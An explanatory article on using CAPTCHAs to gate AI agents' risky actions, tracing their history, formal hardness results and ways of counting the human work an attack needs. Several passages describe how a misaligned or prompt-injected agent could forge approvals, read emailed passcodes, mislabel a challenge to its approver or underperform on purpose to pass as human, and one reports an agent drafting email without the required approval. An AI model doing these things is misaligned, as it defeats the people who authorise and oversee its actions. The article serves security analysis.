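# Human-interactive proofs as gates on AI agents' high-risk actions, and how to measure the human work needed to pass them

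## What is a human-interactive proof, and what would it guard in front of an AI agent?

A human-interactive proof is a test that a computer uses to check that a human is taking part in an exchange. The computer sends a challenge and grades the response. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, which a computer generates and which people pass far more often than programs do. Examples include the distorted word under a sign-up form and the grid of street photographs in which the visitor has to pick out the buses. Websites have used such tests since the late 1990s to keep programs away from polls, free email accounts and chat rooms.

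AI agents have given human-interactive proofs a possible second use. An agent can send email, change files and move money for the person or company that runs it, and some of those actions are hard to undo. A bank or code host could use a human-interactive proof as a gate, meaning a check that somebody has to pass before such an action goes ahead. But a test designed to keep out bots may not show that a person agreed to a payment.

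### Origins

In *Verification of a human in the loop* (1996), the computer scientist Moni Naor proposed a "Turing test" for requests sent over the web. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a human judge tried to tell a person from a machine by conversation. Naor's scheme would require the user to solve a problem before the service processed the request. People would find the problem easy, but the best known programs would get a non-negligible fraction of instances wrong, though not necessarily all. The unpublished manuscript contained no finished test.

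The first working system came a year later at AltaVista, an early search engine. Anyone could submit a web address for AltaVista to index, and some site owners had written programs that submitted addresses in bulk to push their pages up the rankings. Andrei Broder, AltaVista's chief scientist, and his colleagues responded with a picture of random characters in mixed typefaces, rotated and scaled so that the text-reading software of the day could not read them. *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (Baird and Popat, 2002) cites Broder's figure that spam submissions fell by over 95%.

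The group's patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*, which dates from April 1998, lays out the exchange step by step:

1. The user's computer sends a request Q, for example "add my URL to your index".
2. The server picks a random string S and distorts it into a riddle R. The inventors thought eight characters and a five-minute limit sufficient at the time.
3. The server sends back R, the current time T, the request Q, and a scrambled value H(S, T, Q, MS). Here H is a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and very hard to reverse, and MS is a master secret that only the server holds.
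4. The user types an answer A, and the user's computer returns A along with T, Q and the scrambled value.
5. The server computes H(A, T, Q, MS). If the result matches the scrambled value and the time limit has not passed, the answer is right and the server carries out Q.

Because Q goes into the hash, a correct answer can't be used for a different request. But the calculation does not record what the person at the keyboard thought the request was.

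The inventors already called the programs they wanted to stop "agents", meaning scripts that imitate a user's visits. They did not expect to stop all abuse, because a person could always submit junk pages one at a time. They aimed only to reduce it to what they called a manageable trickle, which was sensible for a search index, where one junk page does little harm.

In September 2000 Udi Manber, chief scientist of Yahoo, told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University that bots were joining Yahoo's chat rooms and pointing people to advertising sites. Carnegie Mellon's Manuel Blum, Luis von Ahn and John Langford listed what a good test for telling people from bots would need. A machine should be able to generate and grade it, nearly all people should pass it quickly, nearly all programs should fail it, and it should hold up for years even against attackers who know how it works. They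 coined "CAPTCHA" for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart", and Yahoo adopted a simplified version of one of their designs, in which the visitor reads a single distorted English word.

*CAPTCHA*, a later paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues that formally defined the CAPTCHA, describes a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools. Both schools finished with more than 21,000 votes, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. As at AltaVista, the damage came from the large number of automated submissions.

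### The forms in use

Present-day tests come in three main forms. In reading and image puzzles, the visitor identifies distorted letters, spoken characters under noise, or the squares of a photograph that contain a motorcycle. Some designers also put the answers to use. reCAPTCHA, which von Ahn launched in 2007 and Google bought two years later, at first showed two words, one with a known answer and one from a scanned book that software had failed to read. If a visitor typed the known word correctly, their answer for the other word helped to transcribe the book. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models now solve many text and image puzzles easily.

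In an interactive puzzle, the visitor drags a slider until a missing piece fits its gap, or turns an object until it faces the right way.

Background scoring may not set a puzzle at all. According to course notes from Rutgers University, in 2014 Google replaced its distorted words with a checkbox marked "I'm not a robot". A program examined cookies, the visitor's network address, the smoothness of the mouse movement and the timing of clicks, and showed an image grid only if this evidence was inconclusive. In 2018 Google removed the checkbox. Its software now tracks behaviour through a session and produces a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the visitor is to be human, and each website decides what to do with a low score. Cloudflare's Turnstile is another system of this kind. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) lists the inputs to such systems as browser metadata, device fingerprints (the combination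 of settings that identifies one machine) and traces of how the user interacts with the page.

Background scoring is an odd choice for a gate on a payment. A visitor can get a good score by browsing normally, so the score estimates whether the visitor is a person or a program but doesn't show that anyone stopped to do anything.

### Agents and their approval steps

Definitions of an AI agent vary. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a system that combines a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with ordinary software that lets the model call external tools. The system gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome, and repeats. The software that runs this loop and executes the tool calls is called a harness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, counted a system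 as an agent only if it could do most of a task without continuous input, pursue a high-level goal through several steps, handle vague instructions, and make real changes to its surroundings through tools.

The usual safeguard is to have the agent propose an action and carry it out only if a person approves. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of run-time approval in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which one set of rules blocks the most dangerous actions, another allows harmless ones, and a person decides on the rest.

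*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computing jobs. Its agents may read logs and edit files inside the user's project without asking. They always need the user's approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because doing so could change the agent's own permission settings. They also need approval to submit a job, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

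The person does not have to be at the same screen. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* recommends that an agent send its request to buy shares, for example, to a separate authorisation server. The server notifies the user by phone or email, collects the decision and passes it back to the agent, which makes the trade only if the user agreed. Auth0 sells software for this, so its account illustrates the method but is not good evidence of how well it works.

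These steps have weaknesses unrelated to puzzles. People tire of them. Wang and colleagues note that one instruction to a coding agent, such as reorganising a program's login module, can trigger dozens of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

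In other cases, the agent acts without asking the user. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode gave them no way to approve or refuse its actions in its remote browser.

Another weakness is the route the yes takes to the service. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) models three parties: the human, the service, and the computing platform on which the agent runs. Everything the human sends to the service passes through the platform, so an agent that controls the platform can send a yes of its own. Some services try to get around this by emailing the account owner a one-time passcode, but people commonly give personal agents access to their email, and an agent with that access can read the code.

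A human-interactive proof, such as a CAPTCHA, looks attractive here because it is supposed to require an answer that a program can't produce, whichever inboxes and credentials the program has. A password or passcode stops an agent only as long as the agent can't get hold of it.

### A $50,000 transfer

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its bank accounts so that it can pay suppliers. The agent requests a $50,000 transfer to an account the company has never paid before. The bank sends back a human test and will release the money only if it receives a correct response. In this example, the bank is the service, the test is the gate, and the company's finance director, whose consent the bank requires, is the approver.

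The attacker is whoever wants the money to move without the finance director's consent, and that may be the agent itself. Breckenridge and colleagues give two ways an agent might act against its user. One is misalignment, where the agent pursues something other than what its user wants. The other is prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker could equally be someone inside the company, such as a clerk who tells the agent to pay an account that the clerk controls.

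Which of these the bank is facing makes a large difference. An agent with no human accomplice has to solve the test or find somebody who will. The clerk can solve it at his desk in a few seconds, and the bank receives the same response it would have received from the finance director.

### What a passed test might show

When the correct response arrives, the bank could take it as support for any of three claims.

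The weakest claim is that some human did some work. CAPTCHAs were built to support this claim, and their designers have long thought about it in terms of cost. *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) describes a good test as one that people solve easily but that is too expensive for a program to solve profitably. The claim holds only if programs can't pass alone. Even then, the finance director may know nothing about the payment, because the human could be a stranger at a solving service, a business that sells answers to CAPTCHAs.

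A stronger claim is that the authorised person was present. Soon after Yahoo installed its test, Manber found that showing a human was present was not enough. Abuse of Yahoo accounts kept growing, and at least some of the companies responsible seemed to have people opening accounts by hand for hours a day. "The real problem", he told Robinson (2002), in *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, "is how to tell that somebody is the same person." A distorted-word test cannot distinguish the finance director from a stranger, because both type the same letters.

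The researchers who founded the field also considered proofs of identity. The first workshop on human-interactive proofs, held in Palo Alto in January 2002, began with a definition under which a person might prove over a network that he was human, an adult, or "himself (no one else)", without passwords, biometrics or special devices. But according to Baird and Popat, every commercial use they knew of relied on people being better than machines at reading images of text, which can show only whether a human is present.

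The bank needs to verify a third claim, that the finance director approved this exact action, a transfer of $50,000 to this account. The workshop's definition does not include this claim. She could solve the puzzle herself, at her desk, while believing that she was logging in or releasing a $500 invoice. An agent that controls her screen can put any caption above the bank's picture, and the bank sees only that the letters are right.

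Approval does not need much work either. The finance director can approve the payment by reading the amount and the payee on a device that the agent cannot tamper with and then pressing a button, which takes less effort than finding the buses in a CAPTCHA photograph.

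## How is a test that people pass and programs fail defined and strengthened?

The bank's gate depends on a test that the finance director passes and the agent fails. Naor described such a test informally in 1996. In 2003 von Ahn and colleagues defined it formally. They borrowed a method from cryptography in which designers pick a problem that nobody can currently solve, then prove that anyone who breaks the system has solved it.

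### The 2003 definition

A test V is a program that exchanges messages with a visitor and always ends by accepting or rejecting. A visitor's success over V is the probability that V accepts. The visitor may know exactly how V works, but not the random choices V makes in that exchange, such as which word it drew and how it distorted the letters.

The definition has three parts:

- **People pass.** V is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of people have success greater than β. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, for example, 95% of people would each pass more than nine times in ten. Only trials with people can establish this, and the result may vary by group. Colour-blind people may do badly on a test that relies on colour.
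- **There is a hard AI problem.** The problem is a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D is the probability of drawing each one, and f gives the right answers. For distorted words, S is the set of possible pictures and f maps each picture to its word. A program (δ, τ)-solves the problem if it answers correctly with probability at least δ in running time at most τ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program does this and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find.
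- **A reduction connects the two.** There must be a procedure that turns any program with success greater than η over V into a (δ, τ) solution of the hard problem.

A test that meets all three conditions is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA. η is the highest success rate a program can have if the problem is as hard as believed. A good test has β close to 1 and η close to 0.

MATCHA, one of the paper's own designs, is an example of a reduction. The test displays an image next to a distorted image and asks whether the second is a distortion of the first. Suppose a program passes this test with high probability η, and the database holds N images. Someone could use the program to identify an unknown distorted image by running it on that image paired with each image in the database, then choosing at random among those it calls a match. This finds the right original with probability at least η / (1 + 2N(1 −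 η)).

For 1,000 images and η = 0.99, the reduction guarantees a 4.7% chance of naming the original, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess. For η = 0.5, it guarantees only 0.05%, which is worse than guessing. That makes sense, because a program can reach 50% on one run of MATCHA by always answering "same".

The reduction is much simpler for PIX, the family of tests that includes Yahoo's distorted word. A PIX test shows a distorted picture and asks what is in it. Passing the test is the same task as solving the AI problem, so η equals δ.

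The test's code must also be public. Von Ahn and colleagues imagine a test that draws paragraphs from a secret book and asks whether they make sense. It might work for a while, but it would not count as a CAPTCHA, because anyone who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI.

### The win-win argument

No one can prove that every possible program fails a test that people pass. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that the human brain, viewed as a mechanism, is a program that passes. Designers can at best assume that attackers have no methods much better than the best published ones, much as cryptographers assumed that attackers could not factor 1,024-bit numbers.

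They also argued that designers should choose AI problems with practical uses, so that there is a benefit whether or not the CAPTCHA is broken. Websites can use it to tell people from programs unless a program breaks it, in which case the reduction yields a solution to a useful problem. For example, software that recognises distorted copies of songs and images would help copyright owners find those copies online.

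Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already achieved something like the second outcome. They had written a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time, and they considered their algorithm a significant advance in text recognition. But Yahoo's test had no proven reduction, so a program could in principle have beaten it through some quirk of the design, without researchers learning anything.

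The argument works for computer science as a whole but much less well for the bank. A program that solves the hard problem advances AI research but leaves the bank without a working gate. The bank might not find out in time, since a thief with a working solver has no reason to publish it.

A CAPTCHA only has to resist the programs that exist while the bank waits for an answer, whereas an encrypted document may have to stay secret for decades and so withstand programs that nobody has written yet. The bank can also switch to different puzzles once it learns that a solver exists.

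Still, "hard" in this definition means hard at a given time. The 2003 paper conceded that many AI researchers expected programs to solve all such problems eventually. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes how designers moved from distorted text to recognising objects in photographs, until vision models trained on huge image collections could do that too. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) treats the assumption that some tasks are easy for humans and hard for AI as no longer valid.

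The definition of a CAPTCHA may have helped attackers. *Perceptual Gaps* argues that AI models will inevitably learn any task for which people can label examples at scale. A CAPTCHA generator labels its examples automatically, because it creates each puzzle along with its answer. The definition also requires the generator's code to be public, so an attacker can run it to produce unlimited training data.

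*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* proposes puzzles that people solve by intuition but that agents need a great deal of computation to solve because they plan too much. This approach also depends on a weakness of current agents, which later agents may not have.

### Requiring every answer to be right

If a bank worries about someone factoring its encryption keys, it can use longer keys. AI problems have no equivalent setting, so von Ahn and colleagues suggested repeating the test. If the best program passes a test 10% of the time, it will pass two in a row 1% of the time.

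A test can be strengthened by giving the visitor m tests in series, each with fresh random choices, and requiring more than k passes. If people's success rate on a single test, β, is higher than programs', η, then for any error ε > 0 some choice of m and k lets people pass the series with probability at least 1 − ε and programs with probability at most ε. The number of tests needed grows roughly as ln(1/ε) / (β − η)², so halving the gap between people and programs quadruples it. If people are right 90% of the time and programs 50%, an error of 1% on each side takes 25 tests with a pass mark of 19.

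Repetition does nothing for α. Someone who can't see the pictures once can't see them 25 times.

Puzzles given in series are easy to analyse because the program has to answer each one before it sees the next. A website may prefer to show all the puzzles on one page, but then the program can look at them together and might use one to answer another.

Solving two puzzles can be no harder than solving one. *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles*, by Canetti, Halevi and Steiner, gives an example, shown here for two puzzles. Each puzzle is a digital sealed envelope containing a random 0 or 1, and a correct answer is a different sealed envelope containing the same digit. If nobody can open an envelope or make a disguised copy of one, nobody can solve a single puzzle more than about half the time. With two puzzles, the solver can submit each envelope as the answer to the other. Both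 answers are right whenever the two digits match, which also happens half the time.

With these envelopes, even the person who made the puzzle can't check the answer efficiently. With a CAPTCHA, a program that reads a distorted word as "overlooks" can't easily tell whether it is right, but the server can, because it chose the word. Canetti and colleagues call such puzzles weakly verifiable. A generator produces each puzzle p together with secret check information c, and a verifier uses p, c and the answer a to decide whether a is correct.

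Their theorem covers all puzzles of this kind. In words, if no efficient program can solve one puzzle with probability greater than η, then no efficient program can solve m independent puzzles at once with probability greater than η to the power m. In symbols:

Pr[one right] ≤ η for every efficient program ⟹ Pr[all m right] ≤ η^m for every efficient program

Both bounds allow for a negligible extra amount. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some program solves all m puzzles together more often than the bound allows. To solve a single puzzle, we hide it among m − 1 others that we generate ourselves and run the program on the whole batch. We have the check information for our own puzzles, so we can mark those answers. We keep replacing our puzzles until the program gets all of them right, then take its answer to the original puzzle. Canetti and colleagues prove that this answer is right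 with probability greater than η, which contradicts the assumption, unless some particular puzzle, placed first, makes the program unusually good at the remaining m − 1. In that case, we fix that puzzle in first place and repeat the argument with the smaller batch.

The marking step of the proof works only if the maker can check answers. With the sealed envelopes, you couldn't tell when the companions were correct.

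An earlier theorem by Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed that the program's chances of success fall exponentially with the number of puzzles, but the guaranteed drop was less than 1% per puzzle. For a program that solves half of all single puzzles, about 355 puzzles would be needed to guarantee that its chances halve, whereas under the newer theorem they halve with each additional puzzle.

Requiring more correct answers in a row also makes the test harder for people. A person who gets 90% of puzzles right gets three in a row right 73% of the time and 20 in a row only 12% of the time. The program's chance of getting 20 in a row is about one in a million, so a gate that required this would keep programs out, but it would also reject nearly nine in ten attempts by the finance director.

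### Accepting a good score

Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets (2009) objected in *Chernoff-Type Direct Product Theorems* that many people, "including us", fail a fair share of CAPTCHAs. Earlier theorems proved that programs do worse when several puzzles are shown together, but not that the gap between programs and people grows.

The natural fix is to forgive some mistakes. Let f = 1 − η, the lowest failure rate that any efficient program can achieve on one puzzle. Over m puzzles, a program should make about fm mistakes. Choose a margin γ between 0 and 1, and accept anyone who makes at most (1 − γ)fm mistakes. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that a program is exponentially unlikely to do that much better than its average, even if it sees all the puzzles together:

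Pr[at most (1 − γ)fm mistakes] ≤ (100 / γf) · e^(−γ²fm/40)

People whose failure rate is below (1 − 2γ)f will almost always pass once m is large. Repetition can therefore widen any gap between people and programs that already favours people.

Their proof also hides the real puzzle among home-made ones. But the program may now make some mistakes and still pass, so the proof can't wait for a perfect score on the home-made puzzles. Instead, it always accepts the program's answer if the number of mistakes on those puzzles is within the limit. Above the limit, the probability of accepting the answer falls steadily as the number of mistakes rises.

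### Twenty challenges

Suppose the bank shows 20 challenges and requires at least 14 right answers. If a visitor gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the sum of C(20, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(20−i) for i from 14 to 20, where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i challenges out of 20. A person with p = 0.9 passes about 99.8% of the time, and a program with p = 0.5 passes about 5.8% of the time. The table adds two stricter pass marks and two more accurate programs.

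| Right on one challenge | At least 14 of 20 | At least 18 of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 90% | 99.8% | 67.7% | 12.2% |
| Program, 50% | 5.8% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Program, 85% | 97.8% | 40.5% | 3.9% |
| Program, 95% | over 99.9% | 92.5% | 35.8% |

Someone with poor eyesight who gets 60% of the challenges right, rather than 90%, would pass only a quarter of the time. The program's 5.8% chance of passing is for one sitting. If the bank let an agent start again after each failure, the agent would have about an even chance of passing within 12 sittings.

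The calculation also assumes that the program's answers are independent, but a program that sees all 20 challenges together can make its answers depend on one another. The 2009 theorem doesn't help with so few challenges. With f = 0.5, m = 20 and six mistakes forgiven, γ is 0.4 and the theorem's bound on the program's chance of passing is about 480, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If the bank forgave the same share of mistakes, it would need about 4,500 challenges before the theorem guaranteed a chance of at most 5.8%. Impagliazzo and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds were weak for realistic numbers of repetitions.

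In *Almost Optimal Bounds for Direct Product Threshold Theorem* (2009), Jutla called the 1/40 in the exponent "debilitating" for real CAPTCHAs. He improved the main term to e^(−γ²(1−γ)fm/2), which cuts the number of challenges needed from 4,500 to about 230. *Constructive proofs of concentration bounds* (2010) showed that the best possible theorems for tests that require every answer to be correct are equivalent to those for tests that require only a threshold number of correct answers.

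*General Hardness Amplification of Predicates and Puzzles* (Holenstein and Schoenebeck, 2010) justifies the 5.8% by proving that a program's chance of passing can't exceed the figure for independent attempts by more than a small ε. Otherwise, someone could use that program to build one that beats the assumed limit on a single puzzle.

For 20 challenges and ε = 1%, the program built in the proof can be over 100,000 times as large as the attacker's. So the bank has to assume that even programs that large can't beat 50% on one challenge. Showing that one agent scores 50% doesn't establish this, because a better program may exist.

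Suppose programs improve until they solve 85% of challenges. With a pass mark of 14, they pass the test 97.8% of the time, almost as often as people. Raising the pass mark to 18 reduces their pass rate to 40.5%, but people then fail almost a third of the time. The bank could in principle still separate the two by adding challenges, but it would need roughly 800 to restore pass rates of about 99.8% for people and 5.8% for programs. At ten seconds per challenge, the finance director would spend more than two hours approving one payment, 40 times the work the original test required.

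Once programs are right more than 90% of the time, adding challenges doesn't help. A program that is right 95% of the time passes more often than people at every pass mark in the table, and more challenges widen the gap. With 100 challenges and a pass mark of 93, it would pass 87% of the time and people 21%.

Holenstein and Schoenebeck's theorem requires that an extra right answer never turns a pass into a fail. This excludes rules that reject anyone who scores too well, which a program could evade by giving wrong answers on purpose. To verify that a visitor is a capable agent, *aCAPTCHA* uses tasks that are easy for AI and too hard for people in the time allowed. Such tasks can't show that a visitor is human, because an agent posing as the finance director could fail them on purpose.

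## How is the human work an attacker needs counted?

An attacker whose program can't pass a human test can ask people to pass it instead. Security researchers have therefore tried to count how many human answers an attack needs. Much of this work concerns passwords, because a password guesser may have to take the test thousands of times.

### Guessing passwords online

Websites often defend against password-guessing programs by locking an account after a few wrong guesses. Pinkas and Sander (2002), in *Securing Passwords Against Dictionary Attacks*, described the drawbacks of this defense. Yahoo reported that auction bidders typed wrong passwords into their rivals' accounts to lock them out. Each customer service call about a locked account cost an estimated $25 or more. An attacker could also avoid lockouts by trying one password on each of many accounts.

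Pinkas and Sander wanted each guess to require some human effort instead. They adapted Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor's 1992 proposal against junk email, which makes the sender's computer do a small calculation for every message. One calculation is easy, but sending millions of messages takes a lot of computing. Ali, Caprolu and Di Pietro (2020) put human tests in the same family as these calculations in *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles*. They measure some puzzles by the processor time or memory a solver uses, and human tests by the attention a person gives them.

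The simplest version puts a human test in front of every login, so that N guesses cost N tests. But honest users would have to take a test every time too. Pinkas and Sander's main scheme spares most of them by checking the password first:

- If the password is right and the user has logged in from that computer before, the server lets the user in.
- If the password is right but the computer is unfamiliar, the server shows a test and lets the user in only if the answer is correct.
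- If the password is wrong, the server shows a test for a share p of wrong passwords and refuses the visitor whatever the answer. For all other wrong passwords it refuses at once.

An attacker on an unfamiliar computer can rule out every password that the server refuses at once, without answering anything. The right password and a share p of the N − 1 wrong ones remain, which comes to about pN passwords. Pinkas and Sander compare these to pN sealed envelopes, one of which holds a winning ticket, where opening an envelope costs one solved test. If every password is equally likely, the attacker finds the ticket halfway through on average:

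average number of tests = pN/2

chance of success after c tests = c/(pN)

With a million possible passwords and p = 5%, about 50,000 passwords lead to a test, and the attacker has to answer about 25,000 tests on average. At three seconds each, that takes a person about 21 hours. After 1,000 tests, the attacker has a 2% chance of having found the password. Pinkas and Sander's example uses p = 10%, which gives 50,000 tests and about 42 hours, or five working days.

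The count holds only if the server always treats the same username and password in the same way, either requiring a test every time or never requiring one. If the server decided at random before seeing the password, the attacker could abandon any login that began with a test and start another, and p = 5% would slow the attack by only about 5%. If the server saw the password but made a fresh random choice each time, the attacker could enter every password three times. The right one would bring up a test all three times, but only about 125 of the million wrong ones would, so the attacker would have to solve an average of about 63 tests instead of 25,000.

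An attacker with no helpers could guess the test answers as well as the passwords. If a test has 1,000 equally likely answers and p is 10%, Pinkas and Sander estimate that the attack would take 50 million login attempts, or about a week at 100 attempts a second. So the attacker can break in without any human work, given enough time and a server that doesn't react. Pinkas and Sander advise the server to watch for a rise in visitors who pass the test and then enter a wrong password. The server can then raise p or require several tests per guess, which amounts to setting p above 1.

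In *Addressing Online Dictionary Attacks with Login Histories and Humans-in-the-Loop*, Stubblebine and van Oorschot point out that an attacker can relay such tests to other people. Relaying doesn't change the count, because somebody still has to solve each test. But the count depends on N, and an agent at the bank's gate has no password to search for, so one correct answer releases the $50,000.

### Attackers who hold the puzzles

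Pinkas and Sander's scheme needs a server that keeps the answers secret and rejects wrong guesses, but someone who steals a laptop can try passwords on its encrypted files without going through a server. In *Mitigating Dictionary Attacks on Password-Protected Local Storage* (2006), Canetti, Halevi and Steiner proposed filling part of the disk with CAPTCHAs and throwing away the answers. The owner's password picks out a few of the CAPTCHAs, and the computer derives the encryption key from the password and the owner's answers. To check a guessed password, the thief therefore needs the answers to the CAPTCHAs it picks out.

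They called such puzzles human-only solvable puzzles. People may give different answers to the same puzzle, as long as each person always gives the same answer.

To estimate how much protection this gives, Canetti and colleagues modeled the thief's helpers as an oracle that answers any puzzle correctly, but only a limited number of times. In their example, the disk holds about a million puzzles, each password selects eight, the thief's list has a million likely passwords, and the oracle answers 10,000 times. They counted a password as checked once the thief had answers to four of its eight puzzles. Spending four answers on each password would cover 2,500 passwords, or 0.25% of the list. A thief could cover more by choosing puzzles that several passwords share, but they calculated that even the best choice should cover no more than about 0.9%.

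They acknowledged that real helpers are not like this oracle, which always answers correctly and does nothing except solve puzzles. In the model, an easy puzzle also counts the same as a hard one, and the thief can't alter a puzzle so that one answer helps with two.

The bigger problem is that a disk holds a finite number of puzzles. In *GOTCHA Password Hackers!*, Blocki, Blum and Datta (2013) calculated that two four-terabyte drives could store about a billion text CAPTCHAs, and that an attacker could pay people to solve all of them for about $1 million. That single payment would let the attacker target every account on the server.

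Their alternative, the GOTCHA, makes new puzzles for each password. When a user opens an account, the server generates ten inkblots from the password, and the user gives each one a name, such as "evil clown". The server stores the names in scrambled order. At the next login, it generates ten inkblots from the password the visitor types, and the visitor matches the names to them. A wrong password produces inkblots that fit none of the names. If software can't tell which set of inkblots fits, the attacker needs a person's help to check each password guess.

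GOTCHAs were hard for honest users. Of 58 people who came back after ten days, 17 matched all ten names and 40 matched at least five. The matching took them four and a half minutes on average. Blocki and colleagues paid participants regardless of accuracy, so motivated users might do better. They still concluded that the scheme would have to be voluntary.

Their way of adding up an attack is more useful here than the inkblots. They gave the attacker a budget to divide between computers and people:

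cost = (number of password checks × price of a check) + (number of human answers × price of an answer)

They also proved that an attacker who asks people about some of the passwords on a list raises the chance of success by at most those passwords' share of the list. Asking about 10,000 passwords out of a million adds at most one percentage point. Pinkas and Sander's formula gives the same figure when the server tests every guess.

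### A unit for human work

In *Designing Proof of Human-Work Puzzles for Cryptocurrency and Beyond* (2016), Blocki and Zhou defined one human-work unit as the effort a typical person spends solving one CAPTCHA of a fixed difficulty. An attacker with m units may ask a person for help m times. Each request can be for any task, such as doing sums or writing poetry, provided it takes about as much effort as one CAPTCHA.

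An attacker breaks the CAPTCHA if, with m units of human help, the attacker's computer has a more than negligible probability of correctly answering at least m + 1 challenges, so that at least one answer took no human work.

Blocki and Zhou count only attacks by programs that people have built or might plausibly build within a set period, which they suggest should be 10 to 20 years. Ten years have now passed since they proposed this.

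They suggest a unit of about two minutes, far longer than an ordinary CAPTCHA takes, so that a program's chance of solving the challenge falls to something like 2^−100. That looks optimistic. They cite a program that solved Google's reCAPTCHA 33% of the time. At that rate, it would have to face 64 such puzzles in a row before its chance of solving them all fell below 2^−100. A person doing the same 64 puzzles in two minutes would have less than two seconds for each and could not make a single mistake.

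### Proofs of human work

Blocki and Zhou used the unit to design a proof of human work, a short piece of data that anyone can check to see that a person probably made some effort. They intended it for a currency called HumanCoin, in which people would compete to add the next block of transactions by solving CAPTCHAs. In Bitcoin, computers compete to do this by searching for a number whose hash is small enough.

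A proof starts from a public value x, such as a summary of the latest transactions, and goes as follows:

1. The user's computer picks a random string s.
2. It feeds x and s into a public program. The program uses them to choose an answer σ and draw a CAPTCHA Z with that answer. It outputs Z and a tag, which anyone can use to check a proposed answer but which doesn't reveal the right one.
3. A person solves Z and types in σ. This costs one human-work unit.
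4. The computer hashes x, s and σ together. If the first ω binary digits of the result are all 0, then s and σ form a valid proof. If not, the computer goes back to step 1.
5. Anyone can check the proof by feeding x and s into the same program, testing σ against the tag and recomputing the hash. No person has to look at the CAPTCHA again.

Step 4 is a lottery. Because the hash includes the answer, the computer can't tell which CAPTCHAs are winning tickets until somebody has solved them. Each solved CAPTCHA wins with probability 2^−ω, so a valid proof takes 2^ω solves on average. The chance of having at least one winner after m solves is one minus the chance that all m lose:

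ζ(m, ω) = 1 − (1 − 2^−ω)^m

For ω = 5, each solve wins once in 32 times. A proof takes 32 solves on average, or about 64 minutes at two minutes each. The actual number varies a great deal:

| Solves | Time at two minutes each | Chance of a valid proof (ω = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 3.1% |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 27% |
| 22 | 44 minutes | 50% |
| 32 | 64 minutes | 64% |
| 95 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 95% |

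An attacker breaks the proof system if m units of human help give a success rate noticeably above ζ(m + 1, ω), the rate for someone with one more solve. After 32 solves, the extra solve only raises the rate from 64% to 65%. But with no human help, the definition still allows an attacker a 3.1% success rate. The construction is stricter, because every valid proof contains a solved CAPTCHA, and a program that could solve one in 32 CAPTCHAs unaided would already have broken the CAPTCHA scheme.

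A single proof is weak evidence of how much work somebody did. About one person in 32 gets a valid proof on the first try, and that proof is no different from one that took three hours. This is acceptable for a currency because the luck evens out over thousands of blocks. A bank that wanted 32 units of work could require 32 solved CAPTCHAs and get the same amount every time, but the finance director would then spend over an hour approving one payment.

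### Keeping the answer from the machine that makes the puzzle

A bank that generates a CAPTCHA chooses the word itself, which is harmless because the agent receives only the picture. HumanCoin has no central server, so each miner's own computer makes the puzzles. If that computer had access to the word, it could fill in the answer and keep producing valid proofs with no person present.

A picture and its answer therefore prove nothing to a stranger, who can't check the answer without looking at the picture and can't tell whether the answer came from a person or the generator.

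Blocki and Zhou solve this by hiding the generator's workings with program obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it produces the same outputs, but someone who has the code can't work out what happens inside. The miner's computer can then run the generator and get a picture without revealing the word. Blocki and colleagues had noted in 2013 that an efficient obfuscator would also make it easy to turn CAPTCHAs into GOTCHAs.

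The scheme avoids the main weaknesses of both earlier designs because the answers are hidden and the program can draw new puzzles without limit. There is no disk of human-only solvable puzzles that an attacker could pay once to have solved. Unlike a GOTCHA, the puzzle needs no human input to generate, and a computer can check the answer.

Blocki and Zhou also applied the idea to stolen password files. They proved that an attacker with B units of human help succeeds with probability at most the combined probability of the B most common passwords, plus a negligible amount. Their bound doesn't need Pinkas and Sander's assumption that all passwords are equally likely. It also shows the limits of the method, since if 1% of users choose the same password, one unit of work gives the attacker a 1% chance of success.

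Somebody also has to set up the obfuscated program, and a dishonest party could build in a trapdoor that lets them make proofs without human effort. Blocki and Zhou suggest having several parties do the setup jointly, so that a trapdoor would require all of them to be dishonest.

### Has obfuscation become practical?

In 2016 Blocki and Zhou called their construction a proof of concept and said that a practical obfuscator would be a major breakthrough. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can hide everything about every program. Blocki and Zhou rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, which has a weaker guarantee: if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

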